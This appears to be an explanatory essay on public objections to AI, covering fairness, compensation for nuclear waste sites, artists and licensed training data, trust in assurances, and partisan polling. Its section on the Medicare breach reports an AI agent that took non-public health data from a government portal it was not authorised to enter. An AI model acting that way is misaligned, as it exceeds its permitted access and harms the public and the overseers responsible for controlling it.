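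The most control one person can have over harms like these is a share in a collective decision, such as a vote on whether to allow a technology or how to limit it. People who lose that vote still have to live with the risk, so whether they accept the result will depend partly on how fair they think the decision was.

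## Fairness of the gains, the costs and the decision

People can judge the fairness of a decision in two ways. *Distributive fairness* concerns how the gains and burdens are shared. *Procedural fairness* concerns how the decision was made, including whether the people it affects had a say and can appeal.

A decision can be made fairly but have an unfair outcome, or the reverse. The city that uses AI to screen housing benefit claims could hold open hearings and a vote, in which most residents choose a system that saves them money but makes nearly all of its mistakes on claims from recent immigrants. The immigrants would have had their say, but they would bear almost all the harm. The city could instead install a system in secret, spread its mistakes evenly and use the savings to raise everyone's benefit. Claimants would then have little reason to complain about their share, but they could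 still object that nobody asked them, and raising benefits further would not answer that objection.

People seem more willing to bear burdens when they have a say. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) describes a comparison of Swiss cantons (regions) over three years. In cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, while in those with the least it was 4 points above. The analysis controlled for the usual influences on tax evasion, but the cantons may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's experiment with a rigged vote on self-driving cars offers similar evidence.

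### Less harm in total, and the same harm to some

Companies usually report improvements in AI as totals or averages, which don't show who bears the harm. Suppose the city's system wrongly rejects 100 claims a year, 50 from native speakers and 50 from people who apply in a second language. A new version wrongly rejects only 10 claims from native speakers but still rejects 50 from second-language applicants. The city can truthfully announce a 40% fall in mistakes, but second-language applicants are no safer than before, and their share of the mistakes has risen from half to five-sixths. People who objected on their behalf still have at least as much reason to object.

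Economists' standard remedy for unevenly shared gains and costs is compensation. If a project does more good than harm overall, the people who gain can pay the people who lose and still come out ahead. This helps the losers only if they are actually paid. But even a generous payment can make people less willing to accept a burden, as two economists found when they asked Swiss residents about nuclear waste.

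### Offering money for a nuclear waste site

In spring 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people in a Swiss region that might have to host a nuclear waste repository. They published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), and Frey and Jegen restate the main figures. When asked whether they would permit the repository in their own community, 50.8% of residents agreed, 44.9% were opposed and 4.3% didn't care where it went. The researchers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. Acceptance fell to 24.6%.

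Each resident would receive 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs a year, depending on the version of the question. The median household in the survey earned 5,250 francs a month, so a couple offered the highest amount would have gained nearly three months' typical household income every year. The amount had no significant effect on acceptance, but only about 100 people received each version, so the survey could easily have missed a difference of ten points between the smallest and largest offers.

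Acceptance also fell in a second survey, of 206 residents, from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research. It fell by a third, compared with a half in the first survey. The residents only answered questions and received no money. Those in the main survey also heard the unpaid version first, so the payment may have looked like a sudden change of terms. Putting each version to a separate, randomly chosen group would have avoided this.

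### Why money could lower acceptance

Some residents may have seen the money as a bribe. A person who thinks the government is trying to buy consent may refuse on principle, however much it offers. This would explain why larger offers won no more support than smaller ones.

Others may have taken the money as a sign of danger, reasoning that parliament wouldn't pay so much if the repository were safe. A larger offer should then be more alarming, but it is also a larger reward, so the two effects could cancel out. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) are sceptical of explanations in which payment reveals information, and cite a survey of economic experiments in which such theories fit only about a third of the cases. However, many experiments involve simple tasks, such as sorting papers, that participants already understand. Residents know much less about nuclear waste, so they could learn more from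 the size of a payment.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that payment displaced civic duty. In their account, residents had been considering whether to do their share for the country, but once offered money, they considered whether the risk was worth 5,000 francs. Economists call it *motivation crowding-out* when an outside reward weakens a reason people already had.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a resident accepts the repository when duty and money together outweigh its burden of 5. With a sense of duty worth 6 and no payment, the resident accepts. A payment worth 3 that cuts duty to 1 brings the total to 4, so the resident refuses. If duty stays at 1, a payment worth 5 brings the total to 6 and the resident accepts again. Small payments can therefore do worse than none, while large enough ones work as economists normally expect. The Swiss survey didn't find that recovery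 at higher amounts, so the offers were still too small, the groups were too small to detect it, or lost duty was not the whole explanation.

A sense of duty may also be slow to return. When a daycare centre in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. Frey and Jegen report that lateness stayed at the higher level after the centre cancelled the fine. If a company offers people money and withdraws the offer when they get angry, it may not regain their goodwill.

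Residents could also have been bargaining. Schnedler and Vanberg argue that people may hold back from something they are willing to do because holding back leads others to offer more. They expect this when people have enough market power. A village with the only suitable site would have that power, but a single resident answering a survey has very little.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking residents how dangerous they think the repository is, before and after the offer, and whether the offer insulted them. A rise in perceived danger would suggest that residents took the offer as a warning, and resentment would suggest that they saw it as a bribe. If they merely stopped mentioning their obligations to the country, it would be more likely that the offer had displaced their sense of duty.

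### What happened when real money was at stake

Switzerland soon held real votes on compensation. In June 1993 it selected Wellenberg, in the canton of Nidwalden, as a site for low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. According to Année politique suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, an agreement would give the village of Wolfenschiessen 3.5 million francs a year for forty years and the canton's electricity company free power worth about the same amount. The village voted in favour.

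*Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the national waste cooperative, reports that 63% of the village's voters agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository, but 52.5% of the canton's voters refused the necessary mining concession in June 1995. The developers later proposed only a test gallery, which people expected to have a better chance. NEI Magazine reported that the village again voted in favour, but 57.5% of the canton's voters rejected the proposal.

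The payments evidently didn't stop the village from accepting the repository, although the survey suggested they might. The village had signed an agreement and the money went to the community, whereas the survey described a decision by parliament to pay individuals. This contrast fits Frey and Jegen's argument that rewards weaken people's own motivation when the rewards feel controlling and strengthen it when they feel supportive. But the village might have voted yes without any money.

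Some of the canton's voters may also have had little interest in a solution for nuclear waste because they opposed nuclear power itself. In the Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Survey into attitudes to radioactive waste*, 52% of Swiss citizens opposed nuclear power. Of these opponents, 37% would be prepared to change their minds if the waste could be disposed of safely and permanently, and 53% would still be opposed.

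Elsewhere, compensation has had mixed results. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that annual rebates did not significantly reduce opposition. Opposition depended more on how serious people thought the risk to future generations was, which in turn depended partly on their trust in the Department of Energy. The researchers suggested strict federal standards and local control over how the repository operated.

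Frey and Jegen also describe a survey of 509 township supervisors in Pennsylvania, where tripling a cash offer lowered the supervisors' support for a repository by 11 percentage points, holding constant how much support they expected from other residents. The supervisors thought a larger offer would win over some residents, so its overall effect on their own support could have been smaller.

In *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) report a randomised experiment in which the prospect of a nearby repository made people less willing to accept nuclear power. They interpret this partly as free-riding (enjoying a benefit while leaving its burdens to others) and found that economic incentives reduced it. Payment seems most promising for people who find the risk tolerable but don't see why they should be the ones to bear it. It probably does much less for those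 who think the site is unsafe.

### Things people refuse to price

Money can offend people even when nobody suspects a bribe. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term *taboo trade-off* for weighing a value people hold sacred, such as a human life, against an ordinary one, such as money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000) that putting a price on sacred values provoked moral outrage and led to moral cleansing, in which people try to reaffirm their own values after contemplating the trade.

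A taboo doesn't necessarily rule out every hard choice. Many people who would be appalled to hear a hospital administrator price a child's life might accept the same budget decision if it were presented as a choice between two patients. If so, a city that wants claimants to accept an AI system might do better to spend the savings on faster appeals than to offer each claimant $200 to give up a human decision, because only the cash offer puts a price on the claimant's right to a hearing.

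People who are outraged at the idea of selling something can still be objecting to the consequences they expect. About 90% of people Tetlock surveyed opposed markets for organs and for adoption, according to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about his research. Some may think that human organs should never be for sale, and others that only the poor would sell them. The second objection is about distributive fairness, and a rule that protected poor people could in principle address it. Tetlock therefore asked opponents for their reasons instead of assuming that people who reacted strongly had none.

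### Who loses work and who gains

AI could harm some groups of workers without reducing total employment. Evidence from 2026 on whether this is already happening to young workers is mixed. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

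If AI caused the American and French results, a steady employment total won't reassure a graduate who can't get a first job. It could even strengthen the complaint, because older workers would be keeping their jobs while employers saved money by not hiring new workers. However, if AI isn't the cause, restricting it won't help the graduate get a job.

Many Americans expect AI's gains to be unequal. In ABC News's October poll, similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. Views differed much more by party, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk.

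Republicans are less concerned than Democrats about inequality, but Labow reports that about as many of them want the government to make protecting workers a high priority in its approach to AI. The parties also agree about promoting innovation, so many people evidently want workers protected without giving up on the technology. The poll doesn't show whether protection means keeping people in their present jobs or giving them a share of what AI earns. People who want to keep their jobs might not consider a payment to be protection.

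### Licensed training data and the artists it came from

Many artists object that AI companies trained models on their work without permission or payment, and that the models now compete with them. The lack of consent is mainly a matter of fair procedure, the lack of payment is a matter of fair distribution, and the models can continue to replace artists after both have been resolved. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) describes consent, opt-in and control as central to creators' demands and as a prerequisite for compensation, so a company can't settle the matter just by paying them afterwards.

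Some companies now offer models trained on licensed material. *Dream machine* (2026) lists several, including an image generator from Getty Images that pays royalties to contributors, and Tamber, a music tool launched in May 2026 that is meant to work with musicians rather than replace them. It also describes deals between Stability AI and the record groups Universal and Warner, which would pay creators through the labels' existing royalty systems. A label may hold the rights to a song and license it even if the songwriter would have refused, so a legally licensed model can still lack the artist's consent.

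Artists disagree about what payment would be fair. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports a survey of 252 artists, of whom 81% wanted model makers to have to disclose in detail what they trained on. About 61% saw AI as a threat to art workers, but 46% saw AI art models as a positive development, so at least 16 of them must have thought both. Their answers about compensation fall roughly into these groups:

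| What artists would consider fair | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, such as a flat fee, a share of revenue or a tax on AI | 88 | 35% |
| No payment, provided nobody uses the work for profit | 68 | 27% |
| Free use, or no profit needed | 63 | 25% |
| None of the options listed | 25 | 10% |
| Something else | 8 | 3% |

A commercial company that paid every artist would satisfy the first group if the terms were good enough, and the third group didn't ask for money. But payment alone probably wouldn't meet the objection of the 37% who either wanted no commercial use or rejected all the listed options.

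Paying creators for training data could even increase how much AI replaces them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated work, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. The platform trains its AI on the work of two creators and loses access to a creator's work if that creator leaves. The creator with lower-quality work will leave if her income doesn't cover the cost of staying.

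Suppose one of a platform's two creators needs $300 a month to stay and receives 30% of her sales. Without payment for training data, the platform has to make sure she sells at least $1,000 of work a month, so it keeps the price of human-made work low enough to attract buyers. Now suppose a law requires the platform to share 30% of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. If the AI brings in $4,000 a month, each receives $600. She will then stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform can raise the price of human-made work and let all her customers switch to AI-made work.

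In the model, the AI is equally good and costs the same with or without compensation, and both creators end up with more money when they are compensated. Consumers are worse off, and the platform earns less than if it could avoid paying. These results depend on the platform needing the creators' data and setting the price of their work, so they may not apply to a chatbot company that sells no human-made art. Still, a photographer who wants an income could welcome a law requiring compensation, while one who wants people to keep buying photographs would have a new reason to oppose it.

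Audiences also object to AI music. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports the pattern in its title across three studies. *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (University of Dayton, 2026) describes research in which 88% of people said they preferred human-made music, but within a minute of listening they rated an AI-generated song as highly as when it was labelled human-made. They were still 15% to 25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by sharing it. Improving the songs won't remove that reluctance if listeners already like them.

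Wu and Holmes played people eight pieces of music, half composed by humans and half by AI, and varied whether each was labelled as human or AI. Listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories for pieces labelled as AI, regardless of whether a human or AI had composed them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. A licence might satisfy someone who thinks AI music exploits musicians, but the music would still lack the human composer that some listeners want.

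Trends in listening don't separate these reasons either. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that listeners like AI music less and less, even as record companies sign deals that would pay artists who opt in, but many listeners may not know about the deals. These deals would license AI that imitates existing artists, the use people are least comfortable with, so it would be useful to know whether the artist's agreement changes their minds.

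An experiment could separate objections about consent, payment and lost work by describing the same AI-generated song to eight randomly assigned groups. The descriptions would vary whether the musicians whose work trained the AI had agreed, whether they were paid, and whether the song replaced a commission for a human musician. If opposition fell when the musicians had agreed but not when they were only paid, consent would be the more important complaint. If people still objected when the musicians had agreed and been paid and no commission was lost, their opposition would need another explanation.

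### Is unfairness just self-interest?

A sceptic might say that people call AI unfair when they mean it is bad for them. For example, artists who demand consent also stand to lose commissions. At Wellenberg, the village that would have received the most money for its size voted yes, while the wider canton voted no.

The Swiss survey is harder to explain by self-interest. Someone who cares only about themselves has no reason to accept a repository for nothing and refuse it for 5,000 francs a year, unless the money makes it seem more dangerous or they are holding out for more. Americans' expectations of inequality don't follow income closely either, although a rich person can expect inequality without minding it. The age difference fits self-interest a little better, since young people have more of their working lives ahead of them. In the October poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad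 for society, but so did a majority (53%) of those aged 40 and over.

Better evidence would come from cases where fairness and self-interest conflict. Researchers could ask illustrators about AI that replaces translators, or ask people whether they would accept a rule before they know whether it will help or hurt them. *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) describes an experiment that used an online art exhibition with cash rewards, partly to test whether people who make AI art and people who only evaluate it differ on whether it deserves copyright. For training data, the most useful evidence would come from artists who earn more under a licensing scheme and still oppose it, since protecting their income can't be their reason.

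A complaint may be justified even if the person making it is proven to be self-interested. Someone whose claim the city's system wrongly rejects has an obvious interest in calling the system unfair, but the rejection is still wrong. The city would have to check the claim whatever the claimant's motives.

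## Distrust of the companies and officials who give assurances

Hardly anyone outside an AI company can test its systems properly, so most people have to rely on what the company, a regulator or an outside expert tells them. Someone may reject an assurance about AI because they doubt the people who gave it, without having any view of the technical evidence. More evidence from the same people is then unlikely to help much.

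### Trust and confidence

The psychologists Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist distinguish two reasons for relying on someone. *Trust* is the belief that an actor shares one's values and means well. *Confidence* is the belief, based on its record, that it will perform as expected. A patient may be confident that a software company can build an accurate X-ray tool and still expect it to sell her medical records. She may also trust a small charity's intentions but doubt that it can keep a database secure.

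A good safety record builds confidence more than trust, because a company with bad intentions can do more harm if its engineers are excellent. In a pilot experiment for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 British participants read that experts expected AI either to surpass human intelligence or never to match it. Those who read that AI would surpass human intelligence expected it to be more trustworthy (3.80 against 3.26 on a seven-point scale) but also more dangerous (5.08 against 4.05). They seem to have taken greater ability as a reason both to rely on AI and to fear it.

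People rely most on trust when judging hazards they know little about. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people about 25 hazards. People who trusted the authorities in charge saw less risk and more benefit in unfamiliar hazards, but trust made no significant difference for hazards that people knew a lot about. A chatbot user can judge from experience whether its recipes work, so trust in the company should hardly affect that opinion. Trust should matter more when the company says that its next model will stay under human control, because the user has no experience with which to judge that claim.

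### How much an assurance is worth

Suppose a resident thinks a new AI system has a 50% chance of being safe, and then the company that sells it says it is safe. The more likely the company would be to say the same about an unsafe system, the less its assurance should change the resident's mind.

In a hypothetical group of 200 systems, 100 are safe and 100 are unsafe. If the company would give assurances for 95 of the safe systems and 80 of the unsafe ones, only 95 of its 175 assurances would be correct, so an assurance should raise the resident's belief that a system is safe from 50% to 54%. If an independent body would vouch for 95 of the safe systems but only 20 of the unsafe ones, 95 of its 115 assurances would be correct, so its assurance should raise that belief from 50% to 83%.

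| Source of the assurance | Gives it if the system is safe | Gives it if the system is unsafe | Belief after an assurance | Belief if the source declines to give one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Independent body | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

Given these figures, a resident who hardly reacts to the company's assurance is reasoning well. The company may be telling the truth, but it would probably have said the same thing if the system were unsafe. Repeating the assurance adds almost nothing, because a company that was willing to give it once will give it again. Assurances from about nine such companies, each with separate evidence, would carry as much weight as one from the independent body.

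The company could be declaring 80% of its unsafe systems safe because of poor testing, dishonesty or both. Suppose its tests miss half of the unsafe systems, and it honestly declares those safe. It detects the other half but declares 60% of them safe anyway, which brings the total to 80%. If the company became completely honest but kept the same tests, its assurance would raise the resident's belief to 66%. If it had perfect tests but stayed as dishonest as before, the figure would be 61%. Neither change would achieve much alone, so a company that makes only one may be disappointed by the public's response.

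Residents' initial beliefs matter too. A resident who at first sees only a 10% chance that the system is safe should move to 12% after the company's assurance and to 35% after the independent body's. That resident could trust the independent body, update correctly, and still think the system is probably unsafe.

If a company would say its systems were safe whether or not they were, people have good reason to ignore the assurance, but not to treat it as a warning. The assurance should make them less confident that the systems are safe only if companies give it more often when systems are unsafe than when they are safe. That can happen if companies reassure people only after something has gone wrong, but showing that they do so requires separate evidence.

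Assurances from independent experts do seem to affect how much people trust an AI. In another of Myers and Everett's pilot experiments, 374 participants read about a fictional AI whose developers said it could help design vaccines. Sceptical independent experts then tested it and either confirmed the claim or found the AI no better than existing ones. Participants rated its trustworthiness 4.63 out of 7 on average when the experts confirmed the claim and 3.10 when they rejected it. But the AI also performed very differently in the two versions, finding a promising vaccine in one and inventing proteins that don't exist in the other, so the difference in ratings can't be attributed to the experts' word alone.

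### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news events would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Events that lowered trust, such as officials lying about an accident, had much stronger effects than events that raised it. The only reassuring event with a very strong effect was the creation of a local board with the legal authority to close the plant. Such a board would give residents some control, so they would have less need to trust the managers.

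Slovic suggested several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Accidents and lies are specific events that make the news, while years of careful management produce nothing to report. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable than sources of good news. Distrust can also sustain itself, because people avoid those they distrust and so have fewer chances to find out they were wrong.

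Bad news can also be stronger evidence than good news. Suppose a careful operator has an accident in 1% of years and a careless one in 10%. If a resident thinks an operator is equally likely to be careful or careless, a year without an accident should raise their belief that it is careful only from 50% to 52%, because careless operators also get through most years safely. An accident should lower that belief to 9%, and it would then take about 24 accident-free years to return to 50%. An AI company that has an accident this year can't build such a record for a long time, however much it improves.

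Later studies found that the asymmetry depends on the person and the kind of news. When Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon repeated the exercise in Britain with news about genetically modified food (*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, 2004), bad news again had more effect overall, but people's existing attitudes strongly influenced how they took the news. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry was clearer for specific events than for general policies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who trusted an industry judged information about its companies more favourably. People who trust an industry a lot may therefore be fairly slow to lose that trust, while those who already distrust AI companies will probably believe bad news about them and doubt good news.

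### What Americans think of AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares opinions about AI scientists with opinions about climate scientists and scientists in general. It uses national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center of 1,555 people in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. Respondents answered 13 questions about each group on a five-point scale and rated AI scientists lowest overall. The table gives the average answers to six of the questions, and higher numbers are always more favourable.

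| Question about | AI scientists, 2024 | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.55 | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.99 | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Sharing my values | 2.65 | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.26 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Cutting corners | 2.70 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| Benefiting me | 3.15 | 3.34 | 3.88 | 0.54 |

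AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, which the researchers count as part of prudence. They conclude that this perception drives the negative view of AI scientists. People did not think AI scientists were much more likely than others to cut corners, so they seem less worried about sloppy work than about unforeseeable effects. The gap in trustworthiness was slightly larger, though, and more than twice the gap in competence, so in Earle and Siegrist's terms, AI scientists have more of a trust problem than a confidence problem.

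Overall ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the negativity is more than a passing panic about something new. One year is a short test of that, and not every rating stayed the same. The rating for personal benefit rose by 0.19 points, while the rating for trustworthiness did not change. People apparently found AI more useful but did not trust the scientists who make it any more than before.

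Americans have little confidence in AI companies or the government that might regulate them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI TOPLINE* (2026), 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% over the same period, and all of the increase was among people with no confidence at all. Only 5% had quite a bit or a great deal of confidence in the government. Many people would therefore discount a government's assurance as heavily as a company's. Eom and colleagues found that 29% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate with the public's best interest, and 42% disagreed.

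### Trust, perceived risk and support for limits

Trust helps predict whether people support limits on AI. Bullock and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans about slowing AI development and banning some advanced forms of it, such as AI smarter than humans. Age, income, politics and other background characteristics explained only 6% to 8% of the variance in support for these limits. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised this to 20% to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

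People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support slowing AI down. This link became about half as strong once the researchers took perceived risk into account, and the link between distrust and support for bans disappeared. People who distrust the companies may want limits largely because they expect more harm. But people who already fear AI may distrust the companies for building it, which would produce the same figures. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. The same problem affects the finding in *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) that concern about AI is related to general trust in science.

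Trust in government had the opposite effect in the analysis, with more trusting people more supportive of limits. This result is fragile, because the simple correlation between trust in government and support for slowing AI was almost zero (r = −0.05), and a positive link appeared only when the researchers compared people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI. Two of the three questions in their measure also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. That is closer to confidence than to trust, and people who think regulation would work have an obvious reason to ask for it.

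### The Medicare breach

In 2026 some objections to AI grew stronger instead of being answered. On 19 June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

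OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI emailed the Australian government about it on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and staff first noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office found out about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

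Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). According to the headline of Hollingworth's report, three other government systems were also potentially compromised.

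The known damage was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. But the breach gave people reason to be less confident in OpenAI's control of its agents, and the delay in reporting it gave them reason to be less confident that the company would admit mistakes. The delay also makes a period without reports less reassuring. Three months without a report is good evidence that nothing happened if a company reports every breach within a day, but it is very weak evidence about the most recent twelve weeks if reporting can take 83 days.

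In OpenAI's defence, it searched its own records for incidents like this one and reported what it found. A company that never looked would have had nothing to disclose and might have seemed safer. If the public punishes disclosure as severely as the breach, companies have less reason to look. The government also caused some of the delay, and the messages show that its staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

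Suppose an Australian objected in May that AI companies can't control their agents, and a friend replied that there was no case of an agent breaking into a government system. By October there was one. A pollster who interviewed the Australian in both months would have recorded the same opposition twice and might have called it stubborn, although the evidence for it had become stronger. This example doesn't show how much the breach changed public opinion. Pew's American figures on confidence date from February 2026, so distrust was already widespread in the United States before the breach.

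### Group identity as a shortcut

People who can't check an assurance also have trouble checking whether its source is reliable, so they often rely on what people with similar values think. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues call one version of this *cultural cognition*, the tendency to form beliefs about disputed facts that fit the values of one's group. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), they told participants about fictional scientists with excellent credentials and varied the scientists' positions on issues such as climate change. Participants were more likely to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's position was common among people who shared their values.

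The same group's 2009 experiment on nanotechnology is closer to AI, because most participants knew almost nothing about the subject. Participants who received no information had similar views of its risks whatever their cultural values, but those who read balanced information disagreed according to those values. Answering people's questions about an unfamiliar technology could therefore make some of them more opposed to it.

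Critics dispute the explanation more than the pattern. Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that the theory is nearly circular, because researchers measure people's cultural values partly with questions about political issues and then use those values to explain political disagreement. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) pointed out that people who want only to be accurate will also disagree if they trust different sources. The earlier calculation shows how this can happen without either person protecting an identity. Two residents both think a system is 50% likely to be safe, and both hear the same regulator call it safe. One thinks the regulator would call about 20% of unsafe systems safe and moves to 83%, while the other thinks it would do so for about 80% of them and moves to 54%.

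A person who trusts different sources should accept an assurance from one of them, such as a tenants' association or a union, but a person who is defending a group's position may decide that the union has betrayed the group. *The (im-)moral scientist?* cites evidence that people selectively trust scientific findings in line with their moral values, but this evidence fits both accounts.

### How the parties changed places

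Until recently, AI was unusual among disputed technologies in the United States because opinions of it differed little by party. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology explained 31% of the variance in ratings of climate scientists, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. Liberals rated AI scientists slightly higher than conservatives did. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter cautioned that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet". In October 2025, Eom and colleagues still found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans rated AI as highly risky for society.

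Despite this agreement, the parties had been moving in opposite directions. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. By June 2026, Democrats were the more concerned party, by 56% to 49%, Roser reports. Concern about AI ending humanity diverged even more. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, it rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

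The gap between the parties now varies by question. The table combines Pew's June figures with results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a September YouGov poll.

| View, with pollster and month of 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
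| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg, June–July) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats and Republicans differ little in whether they expect AI to turn out badly, but much more in how serious they think the risks are and what they think of the government's response. Views of the response depend partly on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. A Democrat who distrusts President Donald Trump has a reason unrelated to AI to discount his administration's assurances. But most Republicans also think the government has done too little.

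### Did politicians lead or follow?

The timing suggests that Democratic politicians mostly followed their voters' views on AI rather than shaped them. Democrats' concern about AI rose 25 points between 2021 and 2026, and 15 of those points came by 2023, well before AI became a theme for the next presidential election. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026), which describes the party turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry, did not appear until October 2026.

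Voters don't yet seem to see AI as a Democratic issue either. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a September poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. Ortutay and Sanders found in October that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

Democrats may also worry more about AI because it threatens more of their jobs. *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports that the American counties whose workers are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. However, county results don't show how the exposed workers themselves voted. Differences in where people work also existed in 2021, when Democrats were the less worried party. These differences can therefore explain the reversal only if people began to take the threat to office jobs seriously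 later. That is plausible, since ChatGPT was not released until late 2022.

The evidence that voters follow their leaders on AI is stronger for Republicans. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and moved apart over the next two years, as a new Republican administration promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. Many Republicans may have taken Trump's enthusiasm as a sign that AI was safe or good for the country. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) that voters often adopt a policy after learning that a politician supports it. He used repeated surveys of the same people, and a similar study of AI would have to establish when each person learned Trump's position.

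Trump's support for AI may have made Republicans more relaxed about the technology in general, but many have still turned against having data centres built nearby. The administration has made building AI infrastructure a priority, yet in the Annenberg surveys, Republicans' opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% in February and March 2026 to 54% in June and July. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain much of the rise.

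## Moral objections that do not depend on consequences

Some people would still oppose an AI system even if they trusted everyone who vouched for it, could refuse to use it and received a fair share of the gains. They think using AI for that purpose, or for any purpose, is wrong. *Moralization* is the process by which a preference becomes a judgement of right and wrong. The psychologist Paul Rozin studied it in the 1990s by comparing people who avoid meat for their health with people who avoid it because they think killing animals is wrong. Someone who avoids steak because of cholesterol might eat a steak that had none, but a moral vegetarian would still refuse and would probably prefer that other people refused too.

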